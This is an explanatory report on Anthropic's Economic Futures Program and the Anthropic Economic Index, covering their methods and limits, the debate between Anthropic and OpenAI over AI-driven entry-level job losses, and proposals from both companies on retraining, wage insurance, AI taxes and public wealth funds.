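# Anthropic's Economic Futures Program and AI companies' efforts to shape economic policy

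## How AI companies came to study their own economic effects

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, announced its Economic Futures Program on June 27, 2025. Through research grants, policy symposia and data releases, the company uses the program to study how AI affects jobs and the wider economy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published a policy paper, the Economic Blueprint, that January, and Microsoft and Google ran comparable efforts. Much of the argument about this work concerns the fact that all four companies sell the technology whose effects they are measuring.

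By the spring of 2025, Anthropic already had two parts of the program in place, a public dataset on what people use Claude for and a council of outside economists. By then it had also publicly disagreed with OpenAI about whether AI was about to eliminate entry-level office jobs.

### What the companies can see

Governments measure work mostly by surveying households and employers. The samples are large enough to give a national unemployment rate, but they include few people from any narrow group. The Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records from the company ADP to follow workers in their early twenties in the occupations where AI can do most, because the standard US surveys either do not collect that detail or are too imprecise at that scale.

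Surveys of AI use have a different weakness because they depend on what people remember and choose to report. An August 2024 survey found that 39% of working-age American adults had used generative AI. That figure is useful for measuring how far the technology has spread, but much less useful for learning which parts of a paralegal's or programmer's day have changed.

AI companies collect usage data, the records of what customers do with an AI product, as a by-product of selling it. These records include the conversations themselves, which show what the customer asked for and whether the customer handed over a whole task or worked through it with the model. Outside economists can see them only if the company shares them. Even the Stanford study, which has no connection to Anthropic's grants program, relied on Anthropic's published figures to separate occupations where people use AI to replace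 tasks from those where they use it as an aid.

### How the Anthropic Economic Index counts tasks

Those figures come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring series of public reports and datasets that began in February 2025. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks, as labor economists have done for two decades, so a machine may take over some tasks and leave the rest to a person. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists nearly 20,000 such tasks and links each to one or more occupations. The Index matches conversations with Claude to these tasks.

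The researchers did the matching with Clio, an Anthropic tool in which Claude reads conversations and reports only aggregate results. The main analysis used one million conversations from a single week in December 2024. A small version of Claude first checked whether each conversation might involve an occupational task. The full O\*NET list was too long to give Claude at once, so the researchers had Claude arrange it as a tree, with 12 broad headings at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and the O\*NET tasks at the bottom. Claude then matched each conversation to a task by picking the best fit at each level, starting from the top. The results include only tasks matched to at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

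The Index then assigns each task's conversations to occupations. Many occupations share tasks, so the Index splits the count for a shared task evenly among them. For example, 300 conversations about a task common to three occupations would add 100 to each.

Claude also sorted the conversations by how the person was working with it. A conversation counted as automation if the user delegated a task outright or kept feeding back error messages until it worked. It counted as augmentation if the user refined a draft with the model, asked it to explain something, or had it check work already done. By this measure, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation.

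Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of all queries. About 36% of occupations showed some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% did in at least three quarters. For physical therapists, a typical case from the first group, the data showed AI use in research and patient education but not in hands-on treatment.

The results depend on how accurately the company's own model classifies conversations. Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and judged 86% of the model's assignments to individual O\*NET tasks acceptable. A similar check of the automation and augmentation labels gave 90.7%. However, the test conversations came from users who had chosen to submit feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that this group probably differs from ordinary users.

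A more serious limit is that the Index covers only one company's customers, and the first edition covered only those on the free and individual paid plans of the Claude.ai website. It left out business subscriptions and the API, the interface through which firms build Claude into their own software. That omission matters for the question of jobs. Anthropic found in its January 2026 Index report that augmentation made up just over half of conversations on the website, while automation dominated API traffic. The 57/43 split therefore described the customers least likely to be automating work at scale. Anthropic has included API traffic since the September 2025 edition, and Anthropic (2026) added measures of task complexity, how much autonomy users give Claude and how often it succeeds.

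The Index also counts tasks done with Claude rather than jobs lost or gained. Someone planning their own diet adds to the total for dietitians. Handa and colleagues estimated that 23% of the conversations left after screening had nothing to do with work. They also can't see whether the user pastes the answer into a client report or throws it away after the chat ends. O\*NET is a fixed list, so it leaves out kinds of work that AI might create.

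Even if all of that could be fixed, the count would not show whether AI raises or lowers employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain in a footnote that when workers become more productive, their employer may need fewer of them or may hire more, depending partly on how much extra output customers want to buy. For example, a law firm whose juniors review contracts twice as fast could hire half as many, or it could lower its prices and take on clients who used to find it too expensive. Only employment data can show which happened, and Anthropic does not have its customers' payroll records.

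Outsiders can download the Index's aggregate tables, but they cannot rerun the classification on the underlying conversations. Privacy is a good reason for this restriction. *Clio* (2024), the paper describing the tool, warns that personal details might slip through the tool's safeguards and that even aggregate results could expose something sensitive about a particular community. Releasing the raw conversations would pose a far greater privacy risk. But the restriction also means that economists who want to use the most detailed evidence on AI at work have to trust how the company selling the AI processed it.

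### The Economic Advisory Council

Anthropic had been asking economists for advice from the start. The acknowledgements of the first Index paper thank Anton Korinek and John List, among others, for comments on early findings and drafts. On April 28, 2025 the company made the arrangement formal and named both to a new Economic Advisory Council. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications* lists the eight founding members:

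- Tyler Cowen, George Mason University
- Oeindrila Dube, University of Chicago
- John Horton, MIT Sloan School of Management
- Anton Korinek, University of Virginia
- John List, University of Chicago
- Ioana Marinescu, University of Pennsylvania
- Tomas Philipson, former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers
- Silvana Tenreyro, London School of Economics

These people have established reputations that do not depend on Anthropic, and their work varies. Marinescu, for example, studies employers' power over wages. She was principal economist at the Justice Department's antitrust division from 2022 to 2024, according to the Kleinman Center's *Ioana Marinescu*.

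The council's job is to advise Anthropic on AI's effects on labor markets, growth and "broader socioeconomic systems", and to suggest where the company could extend its research for the Index. Verdict reported at the time that Anthropic meant to add members as the research progressed. The council had ten members by June, according to Hendrick's *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, an article from Korinek's university. In it, Korinek described the job as providing "research guidance" and feedback on Anthropic's assessments of economic impact, so that they capture the full picture. He saw it as one way to tell the people building AI about the "economic implications of what they are creating".

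Korinek takes no pay for his role on the council, to keep his independence as a researcher. It is unclear whether the other members are paid, because the reported terms of the announcement do not mention pay. The council's announced remit is limited to advice and input. Members have no vote on what Anthropic studies and no way to make the company publish a result it dislikes. A member who objected could resign or speak out, which might embarrass Anthropic, but that leverage comes from being a well-known economist and would exist without a council.

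Anthropic also has an agreement with the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research center, to supply the institute's economists with Claude, training and workshops on Anthropic's measurement work. Through the council and this partnership, a fair number of prominent economists were involved with Anthropic's data before the company offered any grants.

### The dispute over entry-level jobs

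On May 28, 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought the subject to a much larger audience. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% in the next one to five years, or by some point between mid-2026 and mid-2030. He gave no probability for this outcome.

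Amodei expected job losses to come from a shift from augmentation to automation, perhaps within "a couple of years or less". Axios reported that he and others feared employers would stop opening new positions, then stop refilling vacant ones, and finally replace existing staff with AI agents, systems that carry out work on their own. Anthropic's data at the time showed slightly more augmentation than automation, so the Index alone did not support the forecast. Amodei was extrapolating from how fast the models were improving.

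He still connected the warning to the research. "The first step is warn," he told Axios, and he hoped the Index would push other AI companies to publish how workers use their models. He said that producers of the technology had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". Critics replied that he was hyping his product, and critics have continued to make that charge about Anthropic's economic work.

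In the last week of June, at a live taping in San Francisco of the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork, the hosts asked whether OpenAI's leaders agreed with Amodei's figure. Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, disagreed. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him as saying, "We've seen no evidence of this." Lightcap added that Amodei was a scientist and that he hoped for "an evidence-based approach". He said OpenAI worked with "every business under the sun" and had yet to see companies replacing entry-level jobs wholesale.

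Lightcap gave no time horizon. He was talking about the present, and was generally confident that society would cope with whatever came later. He thought some change in the job market was inevitable and compared it to the decline of farm work from 40% of American employment in 1900 to 2% today. The employees companies really worried about, he said, were people with decades of routine behind them who would not pick up the new tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was sitting next to him, conceded that whole categories of jobs might disappear, and faster than in earlier technological shifts, but said the inertia of society would prevent anything like half of jobs from going within a few years.

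The two companies were partly arguing about different things. Amodei's forecast covered the years up to 2030, so a lack of visible damage in June 2025 could not refute it. But Lightcap had a fair point about the burden of proof, because a forecast this specific should come with reasons that others can examine. His own evidence was no easier to examine, since it consisted of what OpenAI had noticed while selling to its customers.

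A year later Altman said he had overestimated how many entry-level white-collar jobs AI would eliminate by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

The best evidence from 2026 shows no economy-wide job losses from AI, but it does show a growing employment gap for young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in those occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The study does not establish that AI caused the gap, which shrinks when the researchers account for education.

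The declines cluster in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, according to the Anthropic Index's classification, as one would expect if AI were responsible. In France, Palladino and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people have also fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no statistically significant jump in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but had not started searching. The American results can both be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes one in a less exposed field widens the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations without being counted as unemployed.

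Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reads the data similarly. In July 2026 he wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, though hiring of young people in roles exposed to AI had softened. He did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). But a month earlier, Amodei had argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

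## Why Anthropic pays for outside research and policy ideas

When Anthropic (2025) launched the Economic Futures Program, it argued that AI's effects on work were uncertain and that governments would need evidence and workable policies to deal with them. That argument does not depend on whether McCrory or Amodei is the better forecaster. On the program's page, Anthropic describes these as questions that "no one entity–including AI labs–can answer". Anthropic's usage data cannot show what happens to workers, and only governments can change the tax code or unemployment insurance.

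Anthropic also argues that policy has to be ready before disruption is visible, because public systems change slowly. Its Economic Policy Framework (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of unemployment insurance during the pandemic. Many American states ran it on old computer systems that couldn't handle the number of claims. The states took months to set up emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. A state that waits for mass layoffs before replacing such a system will have to do so while the claims are coming in. This is a good argument for preparation even if Amodei's forecast is badly wrong, since the next wave of claims could come from an ordinary recession.

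McCrory gave another reason at a Harvard forum in September 2026. His team's research, he said, should help society make decisions that Anthropic should not make alone (The Harvard Crimson, *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, 2026). Anthropic will still make some of these choices itself, such as which products to build. McCrory said his team was exploring whether the company could steer its technology toward helping workers rather than replacing them, and that he did not know if this was possible.

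### Small grants and two symposia

The 2025 program consisted of research grants, events where people could present policy proposals, and an expansion of the Economic Index. The grants, called Economic Futures Research Awards, ranged from $10,000 to $50,000. Each came with advice on analyzing Index data and $5,000 in Claude API credits. Albergotti reported that an in-house team planned to make 20 to 50 awards around the world, which would have cost at most $2.5 million in cash. Sarah Heck, then Anthropic's head of policy programs and partnerships, said she wanted the company to be "politically agnostic" in choosing whom to fund.

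Anthropic asked recipients to present their findings within six months. That is long enough to analyze an existing dataset or survey some employers, but finding out whether retraining works requires following people into their next jobs, which usually takes years. Heck argued that quick studies could still be useful because people already used AI widely enough for its effects to show up in existing data, and because researchers could develop methods now for measuring larger effects later.

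Anthropic expected to issue the first awards in mid-August 2025. The program's page names no recipients, and no public list appears to exist. Some economists may have disclosed the funding in their own papers, but without a list, nobody outside the company can tell how many awards it made or how many funded projects never led to a paper. A list would let readers check whether the published results are a fair sample of the work Anthropic paid for.

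The symposia were more visible. Applicants for the Washington event had four weeks from the program's launch to submit a two- or three-page proposal that a government or organization could adopt within 18 months. Anthropic covered the presenters' travel and paid them an honorarium. Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy hosted the half-day event in September 2025. The school's *McCourt and Anthropic explore the promise and uncertainty posed by AI’s impacts* describes the event. Amodei opened by calling for urgent thinking about how to share the wealth AI creates. Tyler Cowen, a member of the Economic Advisory Council, then interviewed Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. The event covered a broad range of subjects. For example, Andreas Kern, a Georgetown professor, spoke about using AI to give central banks early warning of financial crises.

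The London School of Economics (LSE) hosted the second symposium in November. Anthropic expected more than a hundred experts from government, academia and civil society to attend. Anthropic and the LSE jointly chose the presenters through an open call. Anthropic also opened the grants to researchers in the UK and the EU. By then it had committed $10 million to expanding the program.

### Nine ideas that Anthropic did not endorse

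On October 14, 2025, Anthropic published nine policy ideas, most of which came from the council, the Washington symposium or independent researchers. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) groups them by how severe the disruption might be, and says they do not necessarily represent the company's positions.

| Scenario | Idea | Author or named supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly any | Grants to employers who train workers on the job | Abigail Ball and Oren Cass, American Compass |
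| Nearly any | Tax breaks for retraining and keeping workers | Revana Sharfuddin, Mercatus Center |
| Nearly any | Closing corporate tax loopholes | David Gamage, tax policy expert |
| Nearly any | Faster permits for data centers and power | Anthropic; Tyler Cowen |
| Moderate job losses | Adjustment assistance for displaced workers | Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning; Ioana Marinescu |
| Moderate job losses | Taxes on tokens or compute | Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, University of Virginia |
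| Fast, severe change | Sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI | Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy, for a British "AI Bond" |
| Fast, severe change | A value-added tax | John Horton, MIT |
| Fast, severe change | A low-rate tax on business wealth | David Gamage |

The first group of proposals is familiar from labor policy. Ball and Cass would pay employers about $10,000 a year for formal trainee positions, using money that now subsidizes higher education. Sharfuddin argues that the US tax code favors machines over people. A business can deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately, but it faces many restrictions when it deducts training costs, and an employee can receive only $5,250 a year in tax-free educational assistance. She would remove that cap and let firms deduct all job-related training immediately. Unlike the other proposals, faster permitting is a policy Anthropic had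 already lobbied for, as the company acknowledges.

Mittal and Manning's proposal, Automation Adjustment Assistance, copies an American program called Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offers retraining and other support to workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. They suggest starting with about the same funding, $700 million a year, and including mechanisms to expand or shrink the program as displacement changes. If it had to grow, a tax on AI-driven revenue at the most highly valued companies could help pay for it.

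Those mechanisms would matter a great deal. If AI displaced 100,000 workers in a year, $700 million would provide $7,000 each, which might pay for a short course and some help with the bills. For a million workers, it would provide $700 each. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 5% to 10% would put about 8.5 million more people out of work. The same budget would give them roughly $80 each.

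Deciding who is eligible would also be difficult. Workers can apply for help when a plant closes because of imports, since they can point to the job they lost. But the decline in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found came mainly from reduced hiring. Graduates who were never hired can't point to a lost job, so a program modeled on trade assistance could miss the group with the clearest signs of harm so far.

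Korinek and Lockwood ask what governments should tax in the longer term if work stops providing most people's income. Their answer depends on who consumes what the economy produces. As long as humans do most of the consuming, a token tax, charged on AI output sold to end users, could work even if AI has taken over much of the labor. Like a sales tax, it would give the government a share of what people spend on AI services.

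A token tax, which depends on sales to humans, stops working well if AI systems become major consumers of resources themselves, for example by using computing power to design and run more computing power. If the share of AI activity that serves human customers fell from 90% to 10%, the tax would cover only a tenth of the activity. A tax on compute, meaning the chips and other hardware that AI runs on, would still cover all of it, because it does not require a sale to a human.

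Korinek and Lockwood do not recommend taxing compute from the start because it makes investment in AI more expensive, so the economy builds less capacity and has less to share later. They argue that governments might have to accept this if wages and human consumption both shrink as a share of the economy, because there might be no other way to collect part of the gains. Anthropic said such taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its own revenue and profits.

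### From ideas to recommendations

In June 2026 Anthropic started making its own recommendations. The Economic Policy Framework covers the United States and is meant for AI that already exists or will arrive within about a year. It has three tiers, which depend mainly on the unemployment rate. Anthropic now recommends workforce training grants, which it had presented the previous October as someone else's idea. It also recommends tax incentives for keeping workers, though in the form of credits for firms that move staff into substantially different roles when they adopt AI.

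The first tier assumes an ordinary unemployment rate of about 5%, but a lot of movement between jobs. The main proposal is a universal pre-distributive capital account, an investment account that people receive before any job loss so that they own part of the economy's growth. The federal government has already begun to open accounts for children at birth. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to everyone of working age. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or relocate. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the existing accounts can hold only index funds. The company wants to allow shares in AI companies as well.

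Accounts like these take years to grow. At an assumed return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,230 in three years and about $3,900 in twenty. Amodei's warning covered the years up to 2030, and someone who loses a job in 2029 would have gained very little by then. Anthropic acknowledges this and says the accounts must be combined with income support.

One such support is wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. If a worker went from $60,000 to $45,000, a scheme that covered half the gap would pay $7,500 a year. Anthropic cites American evidence that such schemes get people back to work and pay for themselves through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but adds that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The framework also lists drawbacks of several other measures, for instance that tax credits for keeping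 workers can prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud.

The second tier applies at about 10% unemployment. Anthropic would make extensions of unemployment insurance automatic and uniform across states, because the current triggers can take effect late and Congress has repeatedly had to step in. Monthly payments for basic needs would go to people who have used up their benefits and to new entrants who cannot find a first job after a documented search, including the graduates whom trade-style assistance could miss.

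Anthropic also says that, at this level of disruption, it would back government rules and incentives to control how quickly firms replace workers with AI. It argues that the rules must apply to every firm, because one that slows down alone loses business to competitors. This position is surprising because Anthropic's own customers would have to slow down. It is also one of the vaguest parts of the framework. Anthropic does not say how fast a firm could replace its workers, who would enforce the limit, or how a regulator would tell a job lost to AI from one lost to weak sales.

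The unemployment rate is an imperfect measure of AI's effect on work, which is a problem for the whole design. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI. The rate can also stay low while young people struggle to get hired, as the data for 2026 suggest. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labor force participation as well. It also calls for a dedicated government unit to track AI's effects, and for rules requiring AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their products and what happens to workers. But it sets thresholds only for the unemployment rate, so it is unclear what a government should do when the other measures point in a different direction.

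In the third tier, unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Anthropic gives no number, which matters because the rate was close to 15% in April 2020 but about 25% in 1933. For this tier, Anthropic suggests extending unemployment benefits further and moving them toward a common floor, since paying people in proportion to their old salaries becomes harder to justify when they have been out of work for years. It also favors more public spending on jobs such as teaching and care. Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" on new taxes and ways of sharing the money, but it lists options including higher capital gains taxes, levies on AI use, basic income and sovereign wealth funds.

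The shift from ideas to recommendations was only partial. The October 2025 ideas included taxes on tokens and compute for moderate disruption, in which large parts of the workforce would lose jobs. The June 2026 framework includes these taxes only in its third tier, as possibilities. Amodei went a little further in an essay published the same day. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* that Amodei suggested governments could pay for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor.

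According to the framework, some measures that help in a temporary slump could also do harm if demand for human labor stays low, because they tie income more closely to having a job. Anthropic expects governments to phase out some of the earlier tools if conditions approach the third tier. To do so, governments would have to recognize a permanent change while it was happening and withdraw popular programs at the same time.

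### The $200 million research fund

Anthropic announced the Economic Futures Research Fund alongside the framework, with few details. It published the terms on July 22 in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). The company now wants large randomized trials and ambitious pilots, mostly costing between $5 million and $30 million. The whole fund would pay for 40 projects at $5 million each, or six at $30 million. The $1 million minimum for direct funding is 20 times the largest award available a year earlier.

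Anthropic says it made the change because it thinks large projects will have more impact and because it had trouble managing many small grants at once. The 2025 awards were open to PhD students, but the fund accepts proposals only from universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of running large field experiments. Small pilots can still get money through a partner organization that runs a group of them. Anthropic wants grantees to publish what they are learning at key milestones, since a final report might come too late to be useful.

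The agenda has five priorities, and the projects it suggests are much more ambitious than anything a $50,000 grant could cover:

- **AI in the workplace.** Researchers could randomly assign different ways of introducing AI to teams or firms, and compare designs that workers helped to develop with those that managers imposed.
- **Moving between jobs.** A state could hold a "fire drill", rapidly expanding selected training programs to see whether they still work at scale.
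- **Income support.** Long-running pilots could pay people enough to live on without conditions, and track their health and family life as well as whether they work.
- **Ownership.** Trials could test capital accounts, or pay residents a share of the returns from a local data center.
- **Public investment.** Pilots could guarantee jobs to people who have been out of work for a long time, or pay for more teachers and community health workers.

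Trials of this kind would fill real gaps, but even with more money they could not fully show how a policy would work in an economy disrupted by AI. A retraining trial in a healthy economy may succeed because its graduates have vacancies to fill, and the same course could fail if AI had reduced vacancies everywhere. A basic income pilot in one town has a similar weakness, because the recipients still live among people who work and pay taxes. Anthropic recognizes that randomized trials may provide only incremental evidence about an unprecedented situation. The fire drill is an attempt to get closer to that situation, but a state can expand its training programs quickly and still be unable to simulate a collapse in hiring.

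No results are available yet. In June Anthropic promised to say more soon about a first pilot, but the July agenda did not identify one. In late November 2026 the fund's page, Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, listed the five priorities but no awards or recipients. Four months is a short time to select a $10 million field experiment, so the lack of announced awards does not show that the fund has stalled.

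Anthropic has been quicker to give details of Claude Corps, a separate $150 million fellowship announced in the same week as the fund. *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026) describes a plan to teach 1,000 people early in their careers to use Claude and pay them to work full-time at American nonprofits for a year. The first group will have 100 fellows, each earning $85,000 plus benefits, according to The NonProfit Times' *Anthropic Launches ‘Claude Corps’ With $150M Pledge*. At that salary, paying all 1,000 fellows would use $85 million of the budget. Anthropic hopes the fellowship will become a model for something much larger.

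By October, Anthropic was suggesting that its $200 million research fund might not be enough, writing in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that "bolder approaches may be needed". It announced in the same document a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of its shares, if stockholders approve, and possibly more as the company's value grows. It named labor disruption as one possible use. At the $965 billion valuation given in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026), 5% of the company would be worth about $48 billion, or 240 times the research fund. Anthropic has not said how much of that would go to workers, and it will own the new fund outright.

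## How OpenAI, Microsoft and Google entered the same debate

OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity, but argued that "even at the lower end, AI will expand the economic pie". The company's answer to the question of "who gets what slice" is to give as many people as possible access to AI, train them to use it and share the gains. It expects some jobs to disappear, probably faster than in earlier technological shifts.

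Total wages can fall even as the economy grows. Suppose national income is $100 and workers receive $60 of it. If AI raises the total to $110 but the workers' share falls to 50%, they receive $55. The economy has grown by 10% while total wages have fallen by about 8%. OpenAI's argument therefore depends heavily on how the gains are shared, but its first economic policy paper concentrated on producing them.

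### From data centers to a public wealth fund

That paper was *AI in America*, OpenAI's Economic Blueprint of January 2025. In the foreword, Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, compares AI to the car. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of every car and limited cars to 4 miles per hour, while American governments built roads and eventually a national highway system. OpenAI wanted Washington to clear the way for AI as American governments had for cars.

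The company named chips, data, energy and talent as the keys to beating China, and said that building the infrastructure would create tens of thousands of skilled-trade jobs. It warned that an estimated $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and that the money would go to Chinese-backed projects if the US did not attract it. But investors could also fund data centers in Europe or the Gulf, or invest in something other than AI.

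OpenAI also proposed that AI companies volunteer to work with federal agencies on testing their models for national security risks, in exchange for a bar on states regulating those risks. The blueprint opens with five statements of the company's position, none of which mentions people who might lose their jobs.

In July 2025 Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, and his team published a short note on ChatGPT and productivity. It combined two kinds of evidence. OpenAI's own records showed that people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and what they were about. About 20% involved learning, 18% writing, and 7% programming, data science and math, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI takes stab at gauging productivity gains, AI economic impact*. The productivity figures came from separate studies and surveys, which Mousicos (2025), in *These Sectors Are Seeing the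 Biggest AI Productivity Gains*, summarizes:

- **Customer support.** Call center agents were 14% more productive on average.
- **Consulting.** In a lab experiment, consultants worked 25% faster and completed 12% more tasks, and the quality of their work was 40% higher.
- **Law.** Lawyers' productivity rose by at least 34% across six kinds of task. Mousicos gives the largest gain as 240%, but Constellation Research gives it as 140%.
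- **Government.** Pennsylvania state employees saved an average of 95 minutes a day.
- **Teaching.** Teachers saved nearly six hours a week.

OpenAI could not have produced these numbers from usage data alone, because the data includes requests and answers but not how long the work would have taken without AI. The outside studies provide that comparison for particular tasks. In the call center and consulting studies, the less skilled workers gained most, but this result does not show whether employers then hired more or fewer of them.

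OpenAI's material defined one prominent figure in two different ways. The July announcement said that 28% of employed American adults *who had ever used ChatGPT* used it at work. OpenAI's *Unlocking Economic Opportunity in the Golden State* (2025), a companion note on California, gave the figure as 28% of all employed adults and linked to a Pew Research Center survey. The second version appears to be correct. If a third of workers had tried ChatGPT, the first version would mean that only about 9% of all workers used it on the job.

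OpenAI later surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 of its business customers. Users reported saving about 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025). These are the users' own estimates, and the time saved adds to a company's output only if employees do something useful with it.

By October 2025 the company was writing about job losses more directly. In *AI at Work* (2025), OpenAI's Workforce Blueprint, Chatterji concluded that AI was so far "more enabler than replacer". His team had analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations and found that people mostly used AI to find information, get practical guidance or write, and that about a third of messages related to work. But he also reported that the best models matched or beat human professionals on about half the tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI test built from real work such as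 drafting a legal brief. He cited an early version of the Stanford payroll study and warned that, if such trends accelerated, many graduates might be unable to reach "the first rung of the career ladder".

The usage evidence for the label "enabler" came from ChatGPT, so it could provide little information about firms that build AI into their own software. The first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index had the same limitation.

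OpenAI's proposed response was mainly training. It promised to help 10 million Americans improve their AI skills by 2030 through its certifications, and to build a platform that matches workers with employers. It suggested local "talent hubs" to coordinate colleges, employers and unions. It also suggested that small businesses could adopt AI with money from two federal research programs, which distribute more than $4 billion a year.

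Many of these measures would bring customers to OpenAI. For instance, the starter kits it recommends for small businesses could include a library of ChatGPT prompts. The training could still be useful, but like any retraining, it depends on employers still having vacancies.

Six months later, OpenAI had decided that "incremental policy updates won't be enough". Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduced a 13-page paper meant to prepare for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The paper cites as precedents the Progressive Era and the New Deal, which it says "helped modernize the social contract" after industrialization, in a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's newsletter *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists eleven ideas about the economy and nine about safety and oversight.

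OpenAI's most ambitious proposal is a public wealth fund, which would own shares in AI companies along with assets from the broader economy and distribute the returns to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance it, The Decoder reported.

Financing the payments is the hard part. The US has roughly 270 million adults, so paying each $1,000 a year would cost $270 billion. A fund that paid out 4% of its value annually would need about $6.75 trillion, or seven times Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. A smaller fund could still be worthwhile, but for a long time it would only modestly supplement people's wages, not replace them.

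OpenAI also suggested moving taxes from labor to capital. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026) quotes examples including higher taxes on "capital gains at the top", on corporate income and on sustained returns from AI. The Decoder also reports a possible tax on automated labor. The reason is that programs such as Social Security depend on taxing wages. An employee earning $60,000 and their employer together pay $7,440 a year in Social Security tax. If software takes over the job, that revenue disappears, and any extra corporate tax the employer pays on its higher profits does not automatically go to Social Security.

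A third idea is for employers and unions to run temporary pilots of a 32-hour week at full pay. Workers would have to produce 25% more per hour to match the output of a 40-hour week. The 95 minutes a day saved in Pennsylvania would add up to almost eight hours a week, which is just about enough, but the 40 to 60 minutes that OpenAI's own customers reported would add up to five hours at most. Pilots are a sensible way to learn which workplaces could manage it.

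Other ideas closely resemble what Anthropic recommended two months later. OpenAI wants cash payments, training and wage insurance to expand automatically when disruption passes set thresholds. It also proposes tax incentives for firms that retain and retrain workers, a formal say for workers in how their employers use AI, and health and retirement benefits that workers keep when they change jobs.

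Between January 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI came to propose a much larger role for government. At first, it mostly asked Washington to help the industry build and to keep the states from hindering it. By the end of that period, it was also suggesting that the government tax capital more heavily and own a share of the growth. On oversight, it had moved from supporting voluntary testing to supporting audits of the few most dangerous models before and after release. It still wanted more energy infrastructure and wide access to AI.

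But OpenAI committed itself less firmly as its ideas grew bolder. It presented the 2025 blueprint as its position, but called the 2026 ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited people to choose among them. A senator could quote the paper to support a bill taxing AI profits, but could not count on OpenAI to back it. The company offered grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in API credits, for work that developed the ideas. By June 9 it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing potential recipients.

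### OpenAI's work with outside economists

OpenAI's research team was more cautious about the near future than the policy paper. At an event in April 2026, OpenAI's Chatterji and three other researchers argued that widespread use of AI does not automatically lead to immediate job loss. They wanted economists to distinguish between work that AI is likely to automate, work where demand will grow, and roles that still depend on human judgment. This requires linking usage data to information about employers and workers, which is a good reason to bring in outsiders.

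The company's first formal attempt was a 12-month collaboration, announced in July 2025, between Chatterji, Jason Furman of Harvard and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. Furman had been President Obama's chief economic adviser, so he and Strain offered some political balance. The three were to develop a research agenda and metrics for AI's effect on jobs at a new OpenAI Workshop in Washington, but the Workshop was not due to open until May 2026, ten months into the collaboration. As of early December 2026, they did not appear to have published a joint paper, agenda or set of metrics.

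Chatterji's team wrote its large study of consumer use with David Deming, a Harvard economist. Deming had previously worked on the St. Louis Fed's surveys of AI use, Chatterji said in the San Francisco Fed's *The Economic Value of AI at Work and at Home* (2026).

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI opened the Economic Research Exchange, which gives outside economists money and controlled access to usage data. In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offers each project a one-time grant of $25,000 and $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor. Projects last from two to twelve months. A six-month project that receives the monthly payment throughout would get $70,000. Anthropic's 2025 awards, which also called for findings within six months, were at most $50,000 plus $5,000 in API credits.

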